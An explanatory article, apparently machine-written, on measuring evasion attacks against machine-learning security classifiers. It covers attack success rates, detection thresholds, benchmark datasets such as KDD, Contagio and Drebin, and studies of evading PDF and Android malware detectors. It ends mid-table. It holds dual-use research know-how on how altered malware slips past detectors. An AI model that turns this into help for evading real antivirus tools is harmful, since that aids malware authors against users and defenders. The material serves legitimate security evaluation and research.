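# Datasets and pretrained models for measuring attacks on cybersecurity classifiers

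## What an attack success rate measures

A security classifier is a machine-learning model that labels an input, such as a program file, network connection record, web page or email, as malicious or benign. Vendors build these models into antivirus scanners, intrusion detection systems and phishing filters, largely because there is too much material for analysts to examine by hand. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček et al., 2026) cites a count by the antivirus company Kaspersky of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025.

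Malware writers adapt to these models. In an evasion attack, someone changes a malicious input so that an already trained classifier labels it benign. In a poisoning attack, which is a separate problem, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts work on spam filters from 2004 among the early examples of evasion. It reports that in 2013 two groups independently discovered an effective general method for computing the changes needed to evade both linear models and neural networks.

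Researchers report test results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked malicious inputs that the classifier labels benign. The rate depends on several choices the tester makes beforehand, which are easiest to see by following one file through a classifier.

### From a file to a verdict

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 3.2 million real files and also prints the record of a fictitious malicious file, which makes a convenient example. The file is a Windows program in the Portable Executable (PE) format, which consists of headers that tell Windows how to load the program, followed by sections that hold its code and data. It belongs to the WannaCry ransomware family, and 64 of 75 antivirus products flag it.

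EMBER-type classifiers use static analysis, which examines a program's contents on disk. Dynamic analysis runs the program and examines its behaviour. No static method can be right about every possible program, but *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), the forerunner of the 2024 dataset, describes static analysis as an important layer of protection because it can catch a malicious file before anyone runs it.

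Software first extracts features, which are measurements that might separate malicious programs from benign ones. Anderson and Roth show the features of one real, unlabelled program, which occupies 33,334 bytes, imports 41 functions from Windows libraries and contains 170 readable strings, none of them a web address. Sizes and counts are already numbers, but names have to be converted, so a formula assigns each imported function to one of 1,024 numbered slots. Every file becomes a list of the same length, which is 2,351 numbers in their 2018 paper and 2,568 in EMBER2024. Researchers call this numerical representation the feature space.

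The list then goes into the model, which in both EMBER papers is a collection of decision trees (100 in the 2018 version). Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual numbers in the list to arrive at a value. The model adds these values and rescales the sum to a score between 0 and 1. *PhantomCall* (2026), a paper on attacking malware detectors, defines the verdict on a file *m* as malicious if P(*m*) ≥ τ and benign otherwise, where P(*m*) is the score and τ is the decision threshold.

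Suppose the WannaCry specimen scores 0.93 and the threshold is 0.871, so the classifier labels it malicious. An attacker only has to bring the score below 0.871, because the classifier passes any file under the threshold, whether it scores 0.86 or 0.01.

### Choosing the threshold

Anderson and Roth set the threshold of 0.871 using the scores of benign files. To set a threshold this way, a developer chooses a tolerable false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of benign files that the classifier calls malicious. The developer then runs the model on a large set of benign files and places the threshold so that only that share scores at or above it. The threshold also determines the true positive rate (TPR), the share of malicious inputs that the classifier calls malicious.

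The EMBER test set contains 100,000 benign and 100,000 malicious files. At a threshold of 0.871, the model wrongly flagged fewer than 100 of the benign files, a false positive rate (FPR) below 0.1%, and caught 92.99% of the malicious ones. At an FPR just under 1%, it caught over 98.2%. On the newer files of EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues measured a true positive rate of 94.48% at an FPR of 1%.

At a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, a scanner that examines 200,000 harmless files on an office computer would raise 2,000 false alarms. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks require an FPR below 0.1%, and that measuring such low rates requires large test sets. With 1,000 benign files, a single false alarm gives an FPR of 0.1%.

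A threshold can also become outdated. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tests a detector over time on BODMAS, a collection of timestamped Windows files, using a threshold set to give an FPR of 0.1% on the training data. The actual FPR was 0.05% in November 2019, 0.35% in January 2020 and 0.62% in February 2020. Malicious and benign software both change over time, which makes trained classifiers less accurate, an effect known as concept drift. When a paper reports an ASR "at 0.1% FPR", the 0.1% applies to the files used to set the threshold, and the FPR on the test files may be different.

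### What the attacker knows and what the attacker changes

The model under attack is called the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its parameters, and can calculate which changes will lower the score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Those outputs may include the score, which shows whether a change is helping, or only the final verdict, which makes the search harder. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge and may know, for instance, which features the classifier uses but not its parameters. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind, and white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case.

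An attacker who cannot query the target freely can instead train a surrogate model, prepare the attack on that, and then try it on the target. Transfer is how well an attack prepared on one model succeeds on another. It depends heavily on how alike the two models are, so a single pairing is weak evidence. *REPLICANT* (2026) tries ten attacks on 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target, built from seven types of classifier, three feature spaces and two training periods on each side.

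What the attacker changes matters at least as much. A feature-space attack alters only the list of numbers that the classifier reads. A problem-space attack alters the real object, so the result must be a program that still runs and does its damage, or traffic that a computer could send. The two differ widely because the numbers depend on each other. A feature-space attack can set the count of imported functions to zero, but a program that needs those functions would no longer work. NIST reports that methods from image recognition produced examples that could not exist when researchers applied them to security data. It credits Pierazzi and colleagues with formal conditions for a valid altered program.

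*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tests both kinds of attack on AdvDA, a detector that converts each Windows file into an image. Its operators refit it every month with a few hundred newly labelled files. The feature-space attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), is a standard white-box method that shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. It succeeded on 100% of the files. The problem-space attack, MalGuise, is a black-box method that modifies the program itself while preserving its function. Although the PGD result alone would make the detector seem worthless, MalGuise succeeded on 13% of files on average.

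Li and colleagues also used adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Training on MalGuise's output cut that attack's success rate to 5% or less, but it did not help against PGD, which still succeeded every time.

Intrusion detection is a milder case. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports feature-space attacks on four datasets and applies a repair step that pulls the altered records back within permitted values. For medium-sized changes to the records, the repair lowered the success rate of PGD by 15.8 percentage points and that of a simpler, one-step method by 12.2. The reduction might be smaller against an attacker who planned for the repair, which the paper treats as a separate threat.

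### Dataset, target model and budget

An attack success rate depends on the dataset that supplies the malicious inputs, the target model that classifies them, and the attack, which works within some limit. Changing any of these can greatly change the rate.

An attack's success rate depends partly on the dataset. Jurečková and colleagues built a separate classifier for each of three malware families and attacked all three with the same tool. Before any defence, the attack evaded detection with about 96% of the files in two of the families, Mokes and DCRat, and with 77% in the third, Strab. In a small dataset, a single file can also change the rate considerably. After their strongest defence, the rate for Strab was 1.89%, which equals one file in 53, so a second undetected file would have doubled it.

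An attack's success rate depends on the target model. Li and colleagues checked their copy of MalGuise by running it against MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. The attack evaded MalConv more than 90% of the time, compared with 13% for AdvDA on the same pool of malware. They suggest that AdvDA's image network, which looks for broad patterns, is insensitive to small local changes.

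An attack's budget includes a limit on how much it may change the input. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* ran a white-box attack that added a fixed amount of data to each of 1,000 malicious files that its own copy of MalConv had detected. The share of files that evaded detection was 2.6% with 1 kilobyte added and 16.8% with 10 kilobytes. For working programs, the limit is often a share of the file's size, and Li and colleagues let files grow by at most 5%. In feature space, it is usually a maximum change to each number. On average, at most 5% of PGD attacks succeeded against one of Li and colleagues' adversarially trained models when each pixel could move by 2 steps out of 255. With 8 steps, the average rose to 70% at a false positive rate of 2%.

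The other part is effort, which researchers usually count in queries to the target model. In Jurečková and colleagues' test, the attack on the undefended classifier for Mokes needed an average of 16 queries per success. After one round of adversarial training, the attack succeeded on only 6.25% of the files, and the average rose to 932 queries. A cap of 100 queries would have had little effect on the first success rate but could well have reduced the second to nearly zero. *PhantomCall* also measures speed, on the grounds that an attack that takes hours poses a different risk from one that reaches the same ASR in minutes.

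### Two formulas under one name

Once the attack has run, someone has to count, and there are two common ways to do it:

- ASR over all files = evading files ÷ all malicious files submitted to the classifier
- ASR over detected files = files that the classifier detected before the attack and misses after it ÷ all files that it detected before the attack

Two papers from April 2026 show that both denominators remain in use. Jurečková and colleagues divide by all the files submitted. Li and colleagues divide by the files that the detector caught before the attack, to separate the attack's effect from the detector's ordinary failures. *PhantomCall* also divides by detected files and describes this version as the most common. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) divides by all the malware in its test set, so the TPR after the attack is 1 minus the reported rate.

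Converting between a success rate over all malicious files and one over only the detected files requires information that papers do not always give. The undefended Strab classifier caught 89% of the malicious files before the attack, and the reported evasion rate was 77%. If the classifier had previously caught every evading file, the rate over detected files would be about 87%. If the evading files include all those it had already missed, the rate would be about 75%.

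Papers also differ on what counts as a success in the numerator. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), an altered file counts towards the overall ASR only if it evades both the classifier and a second system that looks for unusual files. *PhantomCall* counts evasions first and reports separately how many of those files kept their malicious behaviour. The separate count matters because a broken program that evades the classifier raises the ASR but poses no threat.

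*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an ASR in tests of generative AI as an estimate of a probability, and its argument also applies to cybersecurity classifiers. That probability has a definite meaning only after the tester has stated what counts as success, which population the inputs represent and what the attacker may do. A larger sample would not fix a comparison between two rates that differ in these respects, which the paper likens to comparing three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one.

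### A worked example

Suppose a detector receives 1,000 malicious files and catches 800, so its TPR is 80%. An attacker alters the files, and 200 of the 800 now pass. The 200 files the detector originally missed still pass.

Over detected files, the ASR is 200 ÷ 800, or 25%. But 400 of the 1,000 files now get through, so over all files the rate is 40%. A third figure is possible: a tester who counts only the newly freed files, but divides by all the files, gets 20%. All three describe the same afternoon's work. The first two are connected by a simple rule, provided that the attack does not accidentally expose any file that was passing before:

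TPR after the attack = TPR before the attack × (1 − ASR over detected files)

Here that is 80% × 75%, or 60%, which leaves the 40% that pass.

Suppose the attacker produced one altered version of each file without regard to the threshold, so that the files and their scores stay the same when the threshold changes. The original threshold gave an FPR of 0.1%. The first row of the table shows a lower threshold, which flags more files, both malicious and benign, and the last row shows a higher one.

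| FPR allowed | Caught before the attack | Still caught after it | Freed by the attack | ASR over detected files | Share of all files that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 780 | 120 | 13.3% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 600 | 200 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 400 | 340 | 60 | 15% | 66% |

With the lower threshold, the ASR falls by nearly half, but there are ten times as many false alarms. In the last row, the ASR over detected files drops from 25% to 15%, while the share of malware that gets through climbs to 66%. The ASR drops because the higher threshold leaves only the most blatant files in the denominator, and in this example those are hard to disguise. A detector can therefore have a low ASR over detected files because it catches very little malware before the attack, so the TPR before the attack should be reported alongside it.

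Real results also change with the threshold. Li and colleagues report each of their models at three thresholds, counting only files that all the models under comparison had detected. For one adversarially trained model under the weaker PGD attack, the average ASR was 40% at an FPR of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. With some attacks, a tester cannot get the ASR at another threshold by recounting, as the table does, and has to run the attack again. MalGuise, for example, stops searching as soon as the score drops below the threshold, so a different threshold produces different altered files.

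## The first shared tests: intrusion records and PDF files, 1998–2016

The first widely shared test data for security classifiers came from network intrusion detection. In 1998 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to compare research systems that watch network traffic for attacks. The laboratory wanted data it could share with any researcher, so it built an isolated network and generated the traffic. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues (2000) explain in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* that recordings of a working network would have exposed private messages, and cleaning them would have meant inspecting every email, file transfer and web session. Live attacks could also have damaged the network.

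### A simulated Air Force base

The test network imitated the traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet. Scripts simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, browsing the web and logging in to remote machines. Modified software made a few computers look like thousands. Some of the emails came from public mailing lists, and the team generated others from the word-pair frequencies of about 10,000 real messages.

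Against this background the team launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types (the paper's table lists 32), most of them on three Unix machines. Some scanned the network for weaknesses, and others disrupted a service. The rest gave an outsider access to a machine or gave an ordinary user administrator powers.

Six research groups received seven weeks of labelled traffic to tune their systems, then two weeks of unlabelled traffic to test them. At 10 false alarms a day, the best systems detected 63% to 93% of the attacks whose types had appeared in the training weeks. They missed roughly half of the new attacks that disrupted a service or let an outsider in. Lincoln Laboratory had prepared stealthy versions of some attacks, but nobody altered an attack in response to a particular detector, so the evaluation did not measure evasion. A second evaluation in 1999 added Windows NT machines.

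Most machine-learning researchers encountered the 1998 traffic in a simpler version used for the 1999 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest. Each record summarises one network connection with 41 features and a label, which is either "normal" or the name of an attack. The features include the connection's duration, its protocol, the bytes sent in each direction, the number of failed logins and the number of connections to the same machine in the previous two seconds. The training set has nearly five million records.

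This format made intrusion detection an ordinary classification problem, but it also limited evasion tests. A KDD record contains no packets, so a tester with only the records can run only feature-space attacks and cannot check whether an altered connection could exist or would still do harm.

### McHugh's objections

McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, criticised the DARPA evaluations using the published record, while acknowledging that he knew of no other large-scale attempt at an objective comparison. His most serious objection concerned false alarms, which come from harmless background traffic. Counting them is informative only if the simulated traffic sets off alarms about as often as real traffic does, and he found no evidence that Lincoln Laboratory had checked this. Real networks carry many malformed but innocent packets, and faulty software sometimes produces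 floods of traffic that look just like an attack. As far as he could tell, the simulation included neither.

The simulated network also carried very little traffic. McHugh calculated average rates of 9 to 51 kilobits per second for four of the training days, compared with about 500 for one university building with around 100 workstations. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, as he expected, 10 a day at 51 kilobits per second would become nearly 100 in the university building, and 10 a day at 9 kilobits per second would become more than 500. Lippmann and colleagues considered a system with hundreds of false alarms a day almost unusable.

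McHugh also objected to the attacks. The data contained 114 attacks by users seeking administrator privileges and only 64 scans, although scans were by far the most common hostile activity reported on real networks. An overall detection rate depends on this mix, so it was unlikely to match performance in the field. The attacks in the test weeks also targeted very few machines, with 45 aimed at a single Solaris computer. A participant could have cut false alarms by ignoring most of the network, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so.

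None of this proves that the evaluation ranked the systems wrongly. McHugh's answer to whether the artificial setting mattered was "perhaps and perhaps not", and he argued that the experimenters had to show that it did not. They had published no pilot study that could settle the question.

### What NSL-KDD repaired

In the KDD Cup version, about three-quarters of the records were duplicates, largely because a flood attack produces thousands of identical connections. A classifier could therefore score very well by recognising a few kinds of flood, even if it missed the rarer and more dangerous break-ins.

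In 2009 Mahbod Tavallaee and colleagues released NSL-KDD, which removes the duplicates. They also ran standard classifiers on the data and reduced the share of records that nearly all of them classified correctly. The dataset is small enough for researchers to use whole, so they don't have to draw their own samples and get results that can't be compared.

Tavallaee and colleagues kept the 41 features and the simulated traffic of 1998, and they acknowledged that some of McHugh's objections still applied. Removing duplicates could not add the stray packets missing from the simulation or correct its traffic volume. An attack success rate measured on NSL-KDD, even in a recent paper, is therefore for a classifier of simulated 1998 traffic. New traffic came only with later datasets such as UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017.

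Researchers still use old datasets partly because they need a fixed test to compare systems. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) surveyed 89 public datasets in *Network Intrusion Datasets*. They point out that a fixed dataset represents real networks less and less well as it ages, but that constant updates would make a fair comparison impossible. They also find that most public datasets still contain traffic generated in a laboratory.

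### From spam filters to PDF files

Spammers evaded filters by disguising words that the filters associated with spam or by adding words typical of legitimate mail (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*). Dalvi and colleagues (2004) and Lowd and Meek (2005) formalized this problem, with a limit or a penalty on the attacker's changes. The early work dealt mainly with linear filters, which add up a weight for each word. An altered spam message only has to remain readable, whereas an altered malicious program or document must still run its attack.

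PDF files became the first well-studied case of this harder kind. A PDF can carry scripts and embedded files, and a malicious one uses them to exploit a flaw in the program that opens it. Researchers could download examples from Contagio, an archive of malicious and benign PDFs contributed by malware analysts. It held 10,980 malicious files when researchers used it for the 2016 study described below.

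PDFrate was one of two detectors that became the standard targets. Smutz and Stavrou published it in 2012 and ran it as a free online service. Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, describe it as a collection of 1,000 decision trees that use 202 features, including the file's size, the length of the author's name and the number and position of various objects. The score is the share of trees that classify a file as malicious. Smutz and Stavrou trained one version on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign Contagio files and published a list identifying every file.

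Šrndić and Laskov built the other detector, Hidost, in 2013. It examines how the objects inside a PDF are nested. Each of its 6,087 features records whether a particular path through this structure is present (Xu, Qi and Evans, *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, 2016). Its designers considered it very hard to evade. In their strongest test, the number of malicious files it missed rose from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

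### Three attacks on PDF detectors

From one study to the next, the researchers checked more strictly that an altered file still worked.

| Study | Malicious starting files | Target | Attacker's access | Check that the file still worked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | 500 from Contagio, divided between training and testing | Classifiers they trained themselves | Full knowledge, or a surrogate trained on 100 files | None, as they altered only feature counts | Linear model almost always evaded after 5 to 10 additions, at an FPR of 0.5% |
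| Šrndić and Laskov | 100 from Contagio | The live PDFrate service | Part of the feature list, in some tests also the training data or algorithm | An online analysis service, Wepawet, examined every file before and after | Median score fell from 100% to between 28% and 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | 500 from Contagio | Hidost and a local copy of PDFrate | Scores only | Each file ran in an isolated virtual machine | 500 of 500 evaded each detector |

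Biggio and colleagues were one of the two groups that NIST credits with the general method of 2013. If *x*₀ is the feature list of the original file and *g*(*x*) is the classifier's score for a list *x*, the attack looks for the list that solves

minimise *g*(*x*), subject to *d*(*x*, *x*₀) ≤ *d*max and *x* ≥ *x*₀

The features are counts of keywords in the PDF. The distance *d* is the number of keywords added, and *d*max is the most the attacker may add, which went up to 50. The last condition allows counts to rise but never fall, because removing an object could break the file. The attack starts at *x*₀ and repeatedly moves in the direction that lowers the score fastest.

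Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than the other models because the attack's search stopped early. Far from the decision threshold, a network's score hardly changes when the input does, so the search had no direction to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards known benign files, the attack succeeded far more often. A low success rate for one attack therefore doesn't prove that a model is hard to evade.

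The results are curves showing the share of malicious files missed as the budget grows, which corresponds to an ASR over all of them. The threshold behind those curves is based on very little data. Each test set had 500 files, presumably about half of them benign, and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% on 250 files is only one or two files.

Biggio and colleagues did not turn the altered feature lists into PDFs, but argued that doing so would be straightforward, since keywords are easy to add. Šrndić and Laskov found that some of PDFrate's features could not be changed independently. Changing the author's name, for example, also changed the file's size, which shifted the relative positions of other objects. They rebuilt an attack that PDFrate's designers had simulated, which gives the most informative features values typical of benign files. The attack sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy when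 they changed only the feature values, but had almost no effect when they made real files.

The researchers' own attacks added content that PDF readers ignore but PDFrate counts. The researchers prepared each file offline against a surrogate classifier and uploaded only the finished version. PDFrate had no official threshold for calling a file malicious, so the study has no single success rate. At a 50% threshold, at least three-quarters of the files would have passed as benign in five of the six attacks.

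Šrndić and Laskov gained little from knowing more about PDFrate. Their better attack lowered the median score to about 33% with partial knowledge of the features alone, and to 28% when they also had the training data and the algorithm. One set of altered PDFs had a median score of about 18% on their surrogate, a copy of PDFrate trained on other files, but 37% on the live service. They would have overestimated that attack if they had not uploaded the files.

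They also tested a defence that PDFrate's designers had proposed, an early form of adversarial training in which some of the malicious training files imitate an expected attack. The defence worked against the expected attack, but detection accuracy fell below 10% against a different one.

Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees only the classifier's score. Their program repeatedly made random changes to a file and kept the most promising versions. Each version also had to contact the same internet addresses as the original when opened in the virtual machine. This is stronger evidence that the attack still works than a scan by a service such as Wepawet, which, they note, can detect a malicious payload in a file that no longer runs it. Relying on a scan was less of a risk for Šrndić and Laskov, because their changes did not affect the parts of the file that a PDF reader uses.

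The search took less than six days for PDFrate and about two for Hidost, on one desktop computer. Xu and colleagues reached the 100% success rate by rerunning the search on files that had failed, reusing changes that had worked elsewhere, until every file evaded detection. More than a quarter of the files that evaded Hidost did so through additions alone, the type of change its designers believed it could withstand.

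### The benefits and limits of a shared collection

These studies could build on each other because their targets were public. Šrndić and Laskov released Mimicus, their reconstruction of PDFrate, with its trained models and training data. Xu and colleagues attacked that copy, which avoided thousands of automated uploads to the live service and ensured that the target did not change during the experiment. They also published their own code and data. A year later, *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) used the same 500 files and the same two detectors to test an attack that did not need the detectors' scores, so its results could be compared with those of Xu and colleagues. Drebin, a collection of Android apps released in 2014, later served a similar purpose for phone malware.

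Public detectors also let researchers test whether files that evade one detector evade another. Xu and colleagues ran the files that had evaded each detector through the other. For 388 of the 500 starting files, versions made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate, but versions made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two. They attribute the difference to the detectors' features, since changes to a PDF's structure also alter the counts and positions PDFrate uses, while the changes that evade PDFrate barely affect the paths Hidost uses.

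The same 500 files show how a collection can make a detector look better than it is. Before the attack, Xu and colleagues had reduced Contagio's 10,980 malicious files to 1,384 that showed network activity in their virtual machine and survived being unpacked and rebuilt. The PDFrate copy detected 1,378 of these, while Hidost detected 502, or 36%. Nearly half of Contagio's malicious files were in PDFrate's training set, whereas Hidost was trained on files gathered elsewhere. PDFrate's near-perfect score may therefore be due in large part to its having been trained on many of the files.

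An experiment by Šrndić and Laskov shows that a classifier's high accuracy on one set of PDFs is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, and that the loss can be far greater when the training and test sets are swapped. They trained a classifier on PDFs from 2012 and earlier, collected through the scanning service VirusTotal and web searches. It reached 99.5% accuracy on its own collection but only about 61% on Contagio files. A classifier trained on Contagio was about 98.5% accurate on the other collection.

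The collection probably made the attacks look more effective too. Xu and colleagues kept only files that both detectors had caught, which is a sound way to isolate the attack's effect but leaves out the 882 usable files that Hidost missed without any attack. The remaining 500 exploited just two flaws in Adobe's PDF reader, catalogued in 2007 and 2009. Similar changes tend to work on files this similar, so the 500 successes are far from independent trials. Adding a single page was enough to get 155 of the files past PDFrate, and one longer sequence of changes got 334 past Hidost.

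The detectors had also learned to rely on incidental features of the training data. In one file that Xu and colleagues examined, the number of fonts had the most influence on PDFrate's score. Most malicious files in the training set had no fonts because their makers had not bothered to include any text. The font count therefore separated the two classes well within Contagio, but a malware author could easily start including text.

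## Android malware: Drebin and its successors, 2014–2026

Android users can install apps from outside Google's official store, which gives criminals an easy way to spread popular apps repackaged with malicious code. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) presented a detector small enough to run on a phone and tested it on a large collection of apps. Researchers now use the name Drebin for both the detector and the collection. They became the usual test case for evasion research on Android, as PDFrate and Contagio had been for PDF files.

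### The apps and their labels

Arp and colleagues gathered 131,611 apps between August 2010 and October 2012. About 73% came from Google's store, and the rest from Chinese and Russian app markets, Android websites, malware forums and security blogs. They also included the malware from the Android Malware Genome Project, an earlier research collection.

Drebin labeled each app by submitting it to VirusTotal and checking the verdicts of ten common antivirus scanners. It counted an app as malicious if at least two of them flagged it, so that a single scanner's mistake could not mislabel a benign app. It then removed adware as a borderline case, which left 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones.

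Overall accuracy is a poor measure on this collection because only about 4% of the apps are malicious, so a classifier that labeled every app benign would be right 95.7% of the time. The malware is also repetitive, with four families making up about half of it. As with the Contagio PDFs, a change that disguises one app is likely to disguise others in the same family.

### Yes-or-no features and a linear classifier

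The detector statically analyzes an app's manifest and program code. The manifest, a file every Android app must include, lists the permissions the app requests, the hardware it uses, the names of its components and the system events it responds to. From the code, the detector collects calls to sensitive system functions, the permissions those calls need, and any network addresses.

Each distinct item becomes a feature, set to 1 if the app contains it and 0 if it does not. The collection produced about 545,000 features, but each app contains only a small fraction of them.

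The classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM). During training, this method gives each feature a weight, and it chooses the weights that separate the malicious apps from the benign ones by the widest margin. The score of an app *x* is then a simple sum:

*f*(*x*) = the sum of the weights *w*ₛ of all features *s* that the app contains

Apps in the FakeInstaller family secretly send expensive text messages. The two most influential features for this family were a function call that sends a text message (weight 1.12) and the permission to send one (weight 0.84).

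Arp and colleagues trained the detector on a random two-thirds of the apps, tested it on the remaining third, and averaged the results over ten such splits. It caught 94% of the malware at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. The average American smartphone had 41 apps in 2012, so an FPR of 1% would have meant about two false alarms for every five phones. Nine of the ten antivirus scanners caught less of the malware, but their FPRs were at most 0.3%.

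The random split probably helped the detector, because it put members of the same family in both the training and the test set. When Arp and colleagues left a family out of training, the detector had difficulty recognising it. Adding ten apps from the family to the training set improved average detection by more than 25%. Drebin's performance also dropped sharply when later researchers trained it on older apps and tested it on newer ones.

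### Why Drebin became the default target

Drebin is easy to rebuild, since its classifier only adds up weights, and Arp and colleagues gave the 5,560 malicious apps to researchers who asked. *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, a replication study from the University of Luxembourg, chose Drebin as the most cited Android detector that others had reproduced.

A linear classifier with yes-or-no features is also convenient to attack, because adding or removing a feature changes the score by exactly that feature's weight. A tester who knows the weights and which features an attacker may change can work out, without a search, the most damaging set of changes for any limit on the number of changes. This avoids the misleading failures that Biggio and colleagues first had with neural networks.

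The benign apps were harder to obtain. Arp and colleagues published digital fingerprints that identify them, but not the apps themselves. Researchers could look for them in AndroZoo, a growing archive that held more than 16 million Android apps at the time of the Luxembourg study. The Luxembourg researchers found only 57,307 (46%) of Drebin's benign apps there and replaced the missing ones with others from the same period. Two papers that report results "on Drebin" may therefore have used different benign apps.

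AndroZoo also let researchers assemble collections of more recent apps, selected by year. It records how many of VirusTotal's antivirus products flagged each app, so researchers can set their own rule for what counts as malware. The Luxembourg study required at least six detections, compared with Drebin's two out of ten. A stricter rule leaves out apps on which the scanners disagree, which are probably also the hardest for a classifier.

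*A Deep Dive inside DREBIN* retrained the detector on AndroZoo apps from 2017, 2018 and 2019. On the 2019 apps, the detector reached an F1 score of 0.979. The F1 score combines the true positive rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect classifier scores 1. A version with only 19 of the 1.2 million features still scored 0.908, partly because a single family supplied 78.6% of the 2019 malware. One common system call also separated most benign apps from malicious ones, since it appeared in 97.7% of the benign apps and 17.3% of the malicious ones.

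Most of the other features carried little general information, because at least 88.9% of them in each dataset were component names or network addresses, which an app's developer can choose freely. In one malicious app, changing a single name made Drebin label the app benign, though the change had no effect on what the app did. Drebin had learned an incidental habit of particular malware authors, as PDFrate had with fonts.

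### Neural networks and a hardened linear classifier

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues used the Drebin collection in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) to test whether attacks known from image recognition would also work on malware detectors. They knew of no public neural network that detected malware from static features, so they trained their own, with one to four hidden layers. Accuracy reached 97%, but this is only slightly better than calling every app benign, so the error rates are more informative. The network missed 7.6% of the malware and wrongly flagged 2% of the benign apps, which made it somewhat weaker than Drebin's linear classifier.

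Their white-box attack calculates which missing feature would do most to make the network classify the app as benign, adds it, and repeats until the classification changes or the attack reaches its limit on changes. To keep the app working, they allowed the attack only to add features from the manifest, never to remove any. Even with these restrictions, the attack succeeded on 85% of the malicious apps against the most vulnerable network they tested, measured on altered feature lists.

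They also tried three defences. Cutting the number of features did not help and sometimes made the attack easier. Distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities produced by the first, lowered the attack's success rate slightly. Adversarial training made most of the networks harder to evade, but the benefit depended on the training settings.

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) keeps Drebin's linear form but changes how the classifier learns its weights. Standard training can give a few features very large weights, so an attacker needs to change only those features. The paper's method limits the size of the weights, so the verdict depends on many features.

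Suppose a malicious app scores 1.5 above the detection threshold, and the attacker can add features with weights of −0.8, −0.5 and −0.3. Adding all three lowers the score by 1.6, so the app evades detection. If no weight can be below −0.1, the attacker can still get an app with the same score past the classifier, but must add at least 15 features, which takes more work and leaves more traces.

Demontis and colleagues tested their classifier against attackers with increasing knowledge, starting with one who does not alter the malware. They also used a commercial tool that disguises an app's code without targeting any particular detector. They report that their classifier outperformed earlier classifiers, including other hardened ones, and detected only slightly less malware when there was no attack. They left out malware that encrypts its code or downloads it after installation, because no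 static detector can see that code, so their claim covers only attackers who make a modest number of changes.

### How rounding can hide a successful attack

Many of the standard white-box attacks come from image recognition and work by changing many values a little, such as making pixels slightly brighter or darker. An Android app either requests a permission or does not, so a value of 0.3 for that feature has no meaning. Testers usually run the attack as if intermediate values were possible, then round the result to zeros and ones.

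Suppose an attack on a linear classifier succeeds by raising 40 features of equal weight from 0 to 0.3. Rounding at 0.5 sets all of them back to 0, which restores the original app. The tester then records a failure, even though setting just 12 of the features to 1 would have lowered the score by the same amount and evaded the classifier.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) measured how much the choice of rounding method matters. It compared three methods: rounding at 0.5, random rounding, in which 0.7 becomes 1 with a probability of 70%, and the paper's own method. The last rounds features one at a time, starting with those the attack changed most, and checks the classifier's decision after each.

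They applied these methods to the output of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which tends to make many small changes and is therefore weakened most by rounding. On an undefended neural network, the attack success rate (ASR) was 49.45% with the better of the older methods and 100% with theirs. On PAD-SMA, a defended classifier, it rose from 8.25% to 36.82%. Each comparison used the same classifier and attack, so a tester who used only the older methods would have overestimated PAD-SMA's resistance.

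### The re-examination of PAD-SMA

PAD-SMA, published in 2023 by Deqiang Li, Shicheng Cui and others, combines two neural networks. One classifies apps as malicious or benign, and the other checks for signs that someone has altered an app to evade detection. Li, Cui and their colleagues trained both networks on a mixture of attacks. In the stricter of its two modes, the system treats every suspicious app as malicious.

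Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's σ-binary attack, designed for binary features, succeeded against this defence on 36.34% of the malicious apps with at most 10 changed features, on 89.79% with at most 50, and on 94.56% with no limit. The attack tries to change as few features as possible and checks versions rounded to binary values throughout the search. In earlier tests, the defence had kept an accuracy above 83.45% against 15 white-box attacks with no limit on changed features, which corresponds to an ASR below 16.55%.

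They ran the same attack on other classifiers, all trained on Drebin-type features from MalScan, a collection of 23,196 apps from 2011 to 2018. AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA are neural networks adversarially trained, the first against one attack and the second against several.

| Classifier | FPR without an attack | ASR, at most 10 changes | ASR, at most 50 changes | ASR, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
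| Undefended network | 3.13% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
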